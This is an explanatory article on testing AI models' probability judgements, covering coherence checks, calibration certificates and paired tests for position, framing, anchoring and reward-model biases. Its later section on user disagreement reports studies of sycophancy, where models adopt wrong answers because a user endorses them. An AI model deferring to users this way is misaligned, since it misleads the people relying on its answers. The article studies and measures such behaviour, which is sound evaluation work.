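The test had 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. In 100, one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the other 60 gave passages from a medical paper that supported answering a research question "yes" or "no", or left the answer uncertain. For each label, Li and colleagues asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They then asked which of the three applied. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary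 language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They tested the negation rule on 480 pairs, each made up of a label and its denial.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

If a program had used Qwen's token probabilities and rejected every claim below 50%, it would have rejected both a label and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs. When Qwen stated its probabilities as numbers, it erred in the opposite direction, usually by accepting both. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are read out rather than from the model's underlying judgement. Any comparison between Jev and a language model therefore depends on how the tester obtains the language model's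 credences.

Very confident answers leave less room for error, which might have given Jev an unfair advantage, so Li and colleagues compared only pairs where Jev's credence in a label was similar to the one from Qwen's token probabilities. Jev's average error on these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. Random variation explains little of Jev's incoherence, since repeating identical questions gave a noise floor of only 0.013. Wording may explain more, because Jev's probabilities for "not A" and "either B or C" differed by an average of 0.060, even though the two mean the same thing when exactly one of three labels applies. That difference is almost as large as Jev's negation error. Li and colleagues had no paraphrases of the other questions, so they could not tell how much of the error on those came from wording.

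Jev did worse with three possibilities than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Li and colleagues could tell without an answer key that these probabilities were too high on average. Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.380.

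Moving estimates towards the middle, as the Bayesian Sampler does, would produce some of this pattern. If a forecaster starts with coherent probabilities and moves each one 28% of the way towards 0.5, a claim and its denial still add up to 1, but three exclusive labels add up to 1.14. The average for "either B or C" falls from 0.667 to 0.620, close to Jev's 0.624. The average for "not A" should also fall to 0.620, but Jev's was 0.674, so this can't be the whole explanation. Jev's design isn't public, and Li and colleagues don't attribute its errors to a specific mechanism.

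Jev's yes-or-no probability for a label also differed from its multiple-choice probability by an average of 0.091. A program that used both formats could therefore reach different decisions about the same case, depending on which probability it used. The multiple-choice format is safer for comparing several possibilities because its probabilities always add up to 1.

Newer or larger language models may obey the negation rule better than Qwen does. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 to make judgements in which people commit several kinds of fallacy. Its credences in a claim and its denial summed to almost exactly 1, but some of its answers broke the rules for "and" and "or". Testing only negation would have missed these errors.

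## Does agreement among its judgements show that they are true?

Coherence has one provable connection with accuracy. Any incoherent set of credences has a coherent replacement that is closer to the truth however things turn out. In the earlier example, 0.65 for "safe" and 0.35 for "not safe" replaced 0.7 and 0.4. De Finetti proved the general result for squared errors, and Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) built on it.

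A graph with the credence in "safe" on the horizontal axis and the credence in "not safe" on the vertical axis shows why the replacement always exists. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of the line are the two possible truths. The nearest point on the line to (0.7, 0.4) is (0.65, 0.35), and the step between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either end is greater from (0.7, 0.4) than from (0.65, 0.35) by the square of the step, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Moving to the line therefore reduces the squared distance to the truth by 0.005 whether or not the drugs are safe.

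De Finetti presented his result as a game in which players lose money in proportion to their squared errors. Joyce thought that losing money was only a practical reason to change one's credences, so he treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy. Maher objected in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's assumptions about measuring inaccuracy were implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a later version of the theorem that avoids them. This version holds for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a coherent forecaster expects any other set of credences to score worse. It also shows that no other set of credences scores better than a coherent set in every possible case.

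But the theorem still allows a coherent set to be less accurate than an incoherent one. If the drugs are unsafe, coherent credences of 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "not safe" have a squared error of 1.62, compared with 0.85 for the incoherent credences of 0.7 and 0.4.

The guaranteed improvement may also move a good credence in the wrong direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every coherent pair of credences that is certain to score better than these on the Brier score puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, although the right credence is 0.7. Similarly, suppose 70% of drug pairs like the patient's are safe. The expected error is 0.430 for credences of 0.7 in safe and 0.4 in unsafe, 0.425 for 0.65 and 0.35, and 0.420 for 0.7 and 0.3. Identifying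 the best of these three options requires some knowledge about drugs.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Some philosophers, called coherentists, hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, which requires more than obeying the rules of probability. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained the appeal of this idea in 1946 with the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, but there are many false stories the witnesses could tell, so they would be unlikely to agree on the same one.

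Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, imagines a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 30%. A second witness who names him raises it to 62%, and a third to 86%.

This works only if each witness is credible to some degree. If the witnesses pick names at random, they are right 10% of the time, and Smith's probability stays at 10% however many of them name him. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a story even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. According to Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he and Michael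 Huemer later disproved this under the usual definitions.

Roche defends BonJour by reading him as saying only that each report alone leaves the claim at 50%. But a report that raises the probability of the claim about Smith from 10% to 50% is already good evidence, and two such reports would raise it to 90%.

The witnesses must also be at least partly independent. They are fully independent if, once we know whether Smith is guilty, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other. If the second witness always repeats the first, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 30%. If the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise reports independently, the probability rises to only 34%, compared with 62% if the witnesses are fully independent.

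### More support, less probable claims

Even when the sources are credible and independent, claims that support one another more strongly are not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson published a different proof in 2005. Both results apply to any measure of mutual support that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

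Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets of three claims, with a separate source for each claim. They held fixed the reliability of the sources and the initial probability that all three claims were true. The invented example below does the same. A weak source is twice as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a strong source is ten times as likely.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
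| Before the reports: all three true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 10% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| All three true, after reports from weak sources | 31% | 29% |
| All three true, after reports from strong sources | 77% | 85% |

Strong sources rarely report two or three false claims, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more common in Set 1. A measure of mutual support can use only the first four rows to compare the sets. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Ranking them equally doesn't solve this problem, because the probabilities differ.

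Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses who report the same claim. It fixes the initial chance that a witness is reliable and varies the initial probability of the claim. Suppose some witnesses are always right and the rest affirm a claim at random, with a chance equal to its initial probability. If half of all witnesses are reliable, agreement raises a claim's probability from 10% to 93%, or from 50% to 90%. If only 30% are reliable, it rises from 10% to 76%, or from 50% to 78%. A measure that always counts agreement on the initially less probable claim as stronger support, or always as weaker support, will therefore sometimes favour the claim that is less probable after the witnesses agree.

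Defenders of coherentism have replied that the comparisons should hold more factors equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if they hold enough equal, the link between coherence and truth holds by definition. The philosopher Staffan Angere offers a more modest reply based on computer simulations. He found that, by almost all established measures, greater mutual support went with higher probability in most cases. So mutual support can be a useful but fallible sign of truth if the sources are credible and independent.

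### One model's answers are not independent witnesses

Repeated answers from one language model aren't independent. They come from the same network and training data, so a mistake the model has learned can appear in all of them.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about drug pairs. It is always right on 60% of them, always wrong on another 20% because of fixed misconceptions, and guesses at random on the rest. A single answer has a 70% chance of being right. Now suppose the model is asked the same question five times and gives the same answer each time. If the five answers were independent, each with 70% accuracy, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely at first, the shared answer would have a 98.6% chance of being right. For this model the chance is only 74.6%, and no number of agreeing answers can raise it above 75%, because repeating a question can expose a guess but not a fixed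 misconception.

Agreement between samples is still useful. In the tests by Matta and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated numbers did. But a tester has to use questions with known answers to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are right. The tester can't calculate this by treating each sample as independent evidence.

Consistent answers to different questions may also have a single source. If a model wrongly believes that the antibiotic does not affect how the body breaks down the blood thinner, its answers to the patient may be that the combination is safe, that the dose can stay the same and that no extra blood tests are needed. These answers support one another, but all depend on the same mistake. A second model from another developer would provide more independent evidence, though it may have learned the mistake from the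 same texts.

### Incoherence and error in current models

Peter Potash, the sole author of *Latent Coherence*, tested whether incoherence can identify inaccurate answers. He gave seven models short sets of records and asked for a probability in two ways. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless, and its type is a hidden variable that the model has to infer from the records. Separate prompts asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that the gazette was careful, and the probability of closure on each assumption. The indirect answer combines the last three figures. With the correct values, it is

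0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

and a direct answer should give the same number. Potash measured the difference between a model's direct and indirect answers, called the residual, in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The table gives each model's average residual and its average error against the true probability. The persistent residual is an estimate of the incoherence that would remain after removing variation due to wording. It is based on questions asked in three wordings.

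| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Asking the same question again in different words would help more with GLM than with Gemini. Their average residuals are equal, but much more of Gemini's incoherence persists when the wording changes.

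The table also shows that coherence does little to guarantee accuracy. Opus had no detectable persistent incoherence and DeepSeek had a good deal, but their average errors were almost the same. Even when Opus's direct and indirect answers differed by 0.1 or less, its direct answers were off by 0.24 on average. Some of this error comes from items that described probabilities only in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably translate into different numbers.

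Within each model, however, larger residuals were associated with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Paleka and colleagues had found a similar link between forecasters' incoherence and their Brier scores.

Potash points out that part of his correlation follows from arithmetic. If the direct answer is 0.5 too high and the indirect answer 0.3 too low, the residual is 0.8. The residual can never exceed the combined size of the two errors, so a large residual requires at least one large error. If the two errors were independent draws from the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct error would be about 0.37. This baseline is rough. A misreading of the records could make the two errors similar, which would lower the correlation. Differences in difficulty could raise it, because the items range from simple calculations,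 which every model solved almost exactly, to long chains of vaguely worded reports.

A residual of 0.8 means that the two errors add up to at least 0.8, even if nobody knows the true probability. It doesn't show which answer to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the indirect answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

In one case the check exposed a specific mistake. The item described 300 batteries whose charging speed had been chosen by technicians, not assigned at random. DeepSeek had to estimate how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging. It answered 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the older production line, where slow-charged batteries did better than on the newer line. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines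 were all correct and combined to give the true probability, 0.605.

The comparison between models used only 95 items, and the estimates of persistent incoherence used 57. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, so their ranking is less certain than the general point that coherent answers can be wrong.

### Proving miscalibration without an answer key

A tester with many answers can sometimes prove that a system is miscalibrated without knowing which answers are right. Suppose that over many drug pairs a system gives "safe" an average probability of 70% and, when asked separately, gives "not safe" an average of 40%. If both sets of answers were calibrated, 70% of the pairs would be safe and 40% would not be, which is impossible. The averages add up to 110% but the true frequencies must add up to 100%, so the average calibration error of the two questions must be at least 5 points.

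*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) extends this reasoning to larger sets of logically related questions. Each certificate is a lower bound on a weighted average of the calibration errors for the separate questions, so it can prove that the average error is at least a certain size, but not that calibration is good.

Contradictions about individual cases are not enough for such a proof. Suppose that half of the drug pairs are safe, and that a system answers "Is it safe?" with 100% for every safe pair and 0% for every unsafe one, but always answers "Is it unsafe?" with 50%. Both sets of answers are calibrated, although they contradict each other on every pair, adding up to 150% or 50% instead of 100%. The answers to each question average 50%, so the averages are coherent.

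Now suppose the system also gives (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), with all four combinations of answers equally common. The averages are still coherent, but the answers can no longer all be calibrated. If an answer of 0% for "safe" is calibrated, every pair that receives it is unsafe. All the pairs that receive 75% for "unsafe" would then be unsafe, so that answer should have been 100%. Kato shows that the average calibration error must be at least 1/16. The answers are on average 3/16 away from the nearest coherent ones, so reporting that distance as the proven calibration error would overstate it threefold.

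Kato finds such bounds by imagining a bettor who trades against the system's answers and assumes the worst outcome in every case. The stake on each question may depend only on the system's answer to that question. If the bettor can still expect a profit, the system is miscalibrated by at least that amount. However, the largest bound found this way can be unstable. In the calibrated example, changing the 50% answers to 49.9% when the other answer is 0%, and to 50.1% when it is 100%, raises the bound from zero to more than 0.25. Kato therefore limits how quickly the stakes can change with the answers, which gives a smaller but more stable bound.

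The proof assumes that the tester has described the logical relations correctly. If a list of drug effects leaves one out, the probabilities of the listed effects needn't add up to 100%. The proof also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the bettor chooses each stake before seeing the case. Because the bound applies to the whole set of questions, it can't show which answers are at fault. If a system gives 80% on average to both "safe" and "not safe", all the error could come from either question, with the other perfectly calibrated.

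Kato tested four systems on two collections of texts, news articles and encyclopedia entries, asking which topic a text belonged to and whether each topic did or did not apply. He fixed the analysis in advance. He did not run the main test for Jev on the encyclopedia entries because it had failed a preliminary criterion. All seven certificates from the remaining tests were positive, from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for the small model Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia entries. Jev is calibrated according to its documentation, but under Kato's assumptions its certificate refutes that claim for these news questions.

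The texts had correct labels, so Kato could also estimate the calibration errors directly. The certificates were about half to nine tenths of those estimates. Simple bets that ignored the size of each answer did about as well as more elaborate ones, so most of the detectable error was visible in the averages.

A certificate of zero means only that the answers don't rule out calibration. If 70% of drug pairs are safe, a system that always gives 90% to "safe" and 10% to "not safe" is wrong by 20 points on both questions. It would still pass every coherence check, because the same answers would be calibrated in a population where 90% of pairs were safe. Coherence checks can prove that at least one of a system's credences is wrong, but they put no limit on how wrong a coherent system can be.

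## Does it resist errors known to mislead such systems?

Coherence checks miss any error that shifts a system's answers but keeps them consistent with each other. If the patient's remark "I'm fairly sure these are fine together" raises the model's credence in "safe" from 60% to 90% and lowers "not safe" from 40% to 10%, the answers add up to 100% both times. To find the shift, a tester has to run a paired test, asking the same question in two versions that differ in one feature, here the patient's remark. Testers usually choose the feature by consulting a list of known errors.

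### Bias and instability

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 drug questions in both versions, and its credence in "safe" is 0.06 higher on average with the remark. If the differences for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard error of 0.10/√200, or about 0.007, so random variation can't explain the shift. The tester also asks the plain version twice as a check. The average change between the two runs should be close to zero, and the spread of the changes shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. The tester then reports the direction and size of the shift, which here is an average increase of 6 percentage points in the model's credence when the remark is included.

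A shift that repeats in one direction is a bias. If the remark raised some credences and lowered others by similar amounts, the model would be unstable but not biased. Either fault can mislead a patient who asks once. Averaging several answers reduces instability but doesn't remove a bias, because every answer contains it. A tester who reports only how often answers change can't tell bias from instability.

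When answers are marked right or wrong, the tester counts how many right answers the model loses and how many it gains. Suppose shuffling the answer options changes whether a model is right on 60 of 1,000 questions. If the model loses 31 right answers and gains 29, the order affects individual questions but favours neither version overall. If it loses 50 and gains 10, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports this comparison for eight reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on their performance.

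Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, particularly on a short test. Ku therefore also used an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin, here two percentage points. The newest exam had only 77 questions, too few for such a narrow margin, so Ku ran the equivalence test on 1,037 older questions.

### Order and position

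The order of the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't affect which answer is true, so it is a convenient feature to vary. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and smaller samples in four other languages. They placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The table gives this gap in percentage points for four of their eight models, with extended reasoning switched off.

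| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are much less affected and that models which reason at length are almost immune. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was as large as the smallest model's, and when an English prompt included five worked examples, it had the largest gap of all eight models, at 8.1 points. The multiple-choice evidence on extended reasoning comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little position bias to begin with.

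Chance alone will usually push the measure above zero, because it subtracts the worst of four scores from the best. With 1,425 questions per position, as in the Chinese test, a model that is right 80% of the time could show a gap of up to about two points by chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap of 2.2 points may therefore be noise, but GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points is too large to be noise.

Order can also affect capable models when they compare two long texts. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects. When it chose the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it could recognise the flaw but still didn't choose consistently. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement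 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the candidates are close in quality. A user can guard against the effect by asking in both orders and treating a disagreement as a tie.

### Framing

An "80% chance of success" and a "20% chance of not succeeding" describe the same prospect. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions, giving the probability in one form or the other. Seven models had to advise for or against the action or answer "uncertain". Their advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of comparisons, so a test that counted only those reversals would have missed almost all of the changes.

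In 92% of the changes, mentioning failure instead of success turned a "yes" into "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into "no". To measure how often answers vary even when the wording stays the same, Zhang and colleagues had three of the models answer a smaller set of questions three times. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical wordings and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite wordings. They used a temperature of 0, the least random setting, so answers to the same wording probably disagree more often in ordinary use.

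Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced the changes to 6.7%, about the level of the noise. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability themselves reduced the changes only to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities makes the advice consistent, but the scenarios have no correct answers to check it against.

In a classic 1981 study of framing effects, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble for 600 people threatened by a disease. More people took the sure option when told that 200 would be saved than when told that 400 would die. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested similar choices on older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without reasoning first. Describing outcomes as losses rather than gains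 lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on risky choices and found that those trained to reason were insensitive to framing and order. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models, and each changed its advice in about a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model in that test, changed its advice in 22.8% of comparisons. The two studies may differ because of their tasks. A model can calculate a gamble's expected payoff, which is the same in either frame, but no calculation settles whether a 60% chance of success is good enough to recommend an operation.

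### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Psychologists call this anchoring and measure it by showing people a high number or a low one before they make an estimate:

anchoring index = (estimate after high number − estimate after low number) / (high number − low number)

If people estimate a dose at 450 mg after seeing 600 and at 350 mg after seeing 200, the index is (450 − 350)/(600 − 200), or 0.25. An index of 0 means the numbers they saw had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did.

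*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured the index for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On general knowledge questions the median was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01. The figure for people is about 0.49, so the model was less anchored than people on general knowledge and far more anchored on invented quantities. The paper points out that the high figure may not be a bias, since the number in the prompt was the only information the model had about an invented quantity.

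A better test has to make clear whether the number is informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presents the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Each number is the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. Any systematic shift towards the random number is an error, but a model that is unsure can reasonably shift towards the reliable source's figure, even though it is wrong. A model that knows the answer may ignore both, so a small shift doesn't show that the model can tell a good source from a random one.

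Tests of anchoring can also easily change more than the number shown to the model. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models grading answers gave different ratings after seeing an earlier score and related information. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings shifted the most in absolute terms. But the prompt also presented the task as a revision, and the paper warns that its comparisons don't isolate the effect of the score.

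Earlier studies disagree about whether better models are still prone to anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than any other remedy, but no remedy removed it. Jhang cites another study in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number. Confidence may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are unsure, whether or not their answers are right. A test made up of questions that a model answers confidently will therefore show little anchoring.

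### When the user disagrees

A user's opinion can also be informative. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.8 that a drug pair is safe, and a user who is right on 70% of such yes-or-no questions thinks it isn't. Out of 100 pairs like this one, 80 are safe and 20 are not. The user will wrongly object to 30% of the safe pairs, which is 24, and rightly object to 70% of the unsafe ones, which is 14. After an objection, the correct credence is

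24 / (24 + 14) = 0.63

A drop from 0.8 to 0.63 is therefore the right response, and a test that counted every drop as sycophancy would penalise it. The credence should stay at 0.8 if the user is right half the time, and fall to 0.31 if the user is right 90% of the time. These figures depend on the user's errors being independent of the model's, which they won't be if the user is repeating a website that the model has also learned from.

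A fair test must tell the model how reliable the user is. Randomly assigned opinions are uninformative, but a model that doesn't know they were assigned at random may reasonably assume that a user's opinion is better than chance.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. They attributed this answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the source was more credible. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

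Sound updating would produce the same pattern, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the shifts were the right size, because it recorded only which option each of these models chose. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer to a ten-option question and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. If a source that is right half the time names another option, the model's credence in its answer should fall to 0.68, and it should keep that answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, the credence should fall to 0.29, and the model should switch. But if the model had put the whole remaining 0.2 on the option the source named, it should switch even if the source is right only half the time. Shapira and colleagues always endorsed the wrong option that another model found most plausible, so their test may include many cases like this last one.

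One can isolate the user's influence by comparing how a model responds to the same claim from the user and from someone else. The four models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an uncredentialed third party. *BASIL* (2025) bases its measure of sycophancy on this comparison. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 when a third party believes it and 0.75 when the user does, attributing the belief to the user has raised the model's credence by 25%. *BASIL* also compares each credence with the one that Bayes' rule requires, which shows whether a model updates too much or too little.

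Researchers have usually explained sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval, which training on human feedback rewards. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A false belief stated by the user had about the same effect on the answers in both cases. This suggests that the user's statement changes more than what the model tells the user, though both conditions measure only the model's output.

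A low rate of agreement with users can also be a sign of stubbornness. In another comparison, the model had answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from the trustworthy source, even though half of that source's suggestions were correct. When prompts warned against agreeing with users, the models adopted fewer suggestions from both sources.

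Shapira and colleagues found the same connection inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreement with users. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. The models then agreed with users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

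### Popular misconceptions

Other errors come from the training text, which contains popular myths alongside their refutations. TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, consists of questions that tend to elicit these myths. One question is which company makes the objectively best razor. According to *DISCO* (2025), models often answered "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans. In a revised version with 791 questions, the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

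More recent studies disagree about whether people or models are more prone to myths. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), which used 28 items about autism, models were wrong 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%. GPT-4, the best of the models, was wrong 41.6% of the time. The models did worse than people on myths about autistic people's social and emotional abilities, but better on widely debunked claims, such as the idea that screen use causes autism. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested 50 myths, including the claim that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and found that people were more prone to them than models. Such comparisons also depend on which people take part. In the autism study, 19.7% of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person. Both studies are older than today's leading models.

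A model can do badly on a test of myths without having absorbed them. If every item is a myth, a model that agrees with any statement will get them all wrong, and one that guesses will get half wrong. A paired test would match each myth with an equally obscure claim on the same subject that has no popular myth attached to it. More errors on the myths than on the matched claims would be evidence that the model has absorbed a misconception.

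A model can also pass without knowing the facts if the true answers share a style. Refutations of myths often contain words like "no" or "not", so a model that prefers denials will do well. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by rewriting the answers. The rewritten false answers are meant to contain a negation but still assert the myth, as in the invented example "Nobody should doubt that ostriches bury their heads in the sand." The rewriting is difficult because a small slip makes the false answer true.

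### Length and confident wording

Style can mislead a model when it judges a text, whether it is grading an answer or weighing a source. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, programs that score answers so that developers can train chatbots to produce high-scoring ones. Four were recent models near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

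One test of whether length misleads reward models compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a short correct answer and with a padded version of the same correct answer. The wrong answers and the short correct ones averaged under 200 words, and the padded ones averaged 477. A sound reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

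One test for bias towards confident wording compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also favoured options in certain positions in a list.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They removed the part of every activation that lay along that direction. This method reduced the biases for length and hedging and, in some of the models, the bias for position. Average accuracy on a general benchmark, originally 70.1%, never fell below 69.3%.

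Agreement with users was hard to correct. A user's wrong suggestion led each reward model to prefer the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Any correction that reduced this also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had some other drawback. Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection in chatbots.

Some of these wrong answers may reflect instability instead of deference. The DeBERTa model preferred the wrong answer in 63% of cases when the user suggested it, but it also abandoned the correct answer in 40% of cases when the user endorsed it. Any change to the prompt seems to disrupt its choices. A model from the Allen Institute for AI followed 58% of the wrong suggestions but abandoned a correct answer that the user endorsed in only 0.4% of cases, so nearly all of its errors come from the user's opinion. All five reward models are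 small, and Fein and colleagues did not test how much chatbots learn these biases from them.

### Errors missing from the list

The main objection to these tests is that a system can resist every error on the list and still make others that nobody has thought of. Most of the list also comes from human psychology. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up human biases, but they have no obvious reason to share people's other weaknesses. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's finding that models' errors on such tasks were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike people's.

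A model's bias may differ in size or direction from the human bias in the same area. People tend to prefer the status quo, but in one large set of tests that Jhang cites, models on average preferred change. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models leaned towards optimism when they had to infer a probability, while two Anthropic models leaned towards pessimism. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate. A tester who assumed that every model was too optimistic would have corrected the two Anthropic models in the wrong direction.

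Automated searches for failures can extend the list. A program makes many small changes to a question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different name for the patient, an extra blank line or a remark about the weather. It runs a paired test on each change and keeps those whose effect exceeds the noise floor. Some harmless changes will pass by chance. If 20 of 1,000 changes have a real effect and 5% of the harmless ones pass the test, the program will keep about 49 false alarms. Testing the kept changes again on new questions would reduce the false alarms to two or three.

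Systematic measurement has found errors that we wouldn't expect from human psychology. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' scores with the probabilities that ten language models assigned to the wording of each answer. The scores rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. This bias also resisted the simple correction.

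A search can test only the changes its designers built it to make, and someone still has to decide which of those are irrelevant, since the patient's age might affect the answer even though the patient's name shouldn't. Paired tests also can't detect an error that appears in both versions, such as a fixed misconception about the antibiotic.

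## Do test results hold for questions whose answers are unknown?

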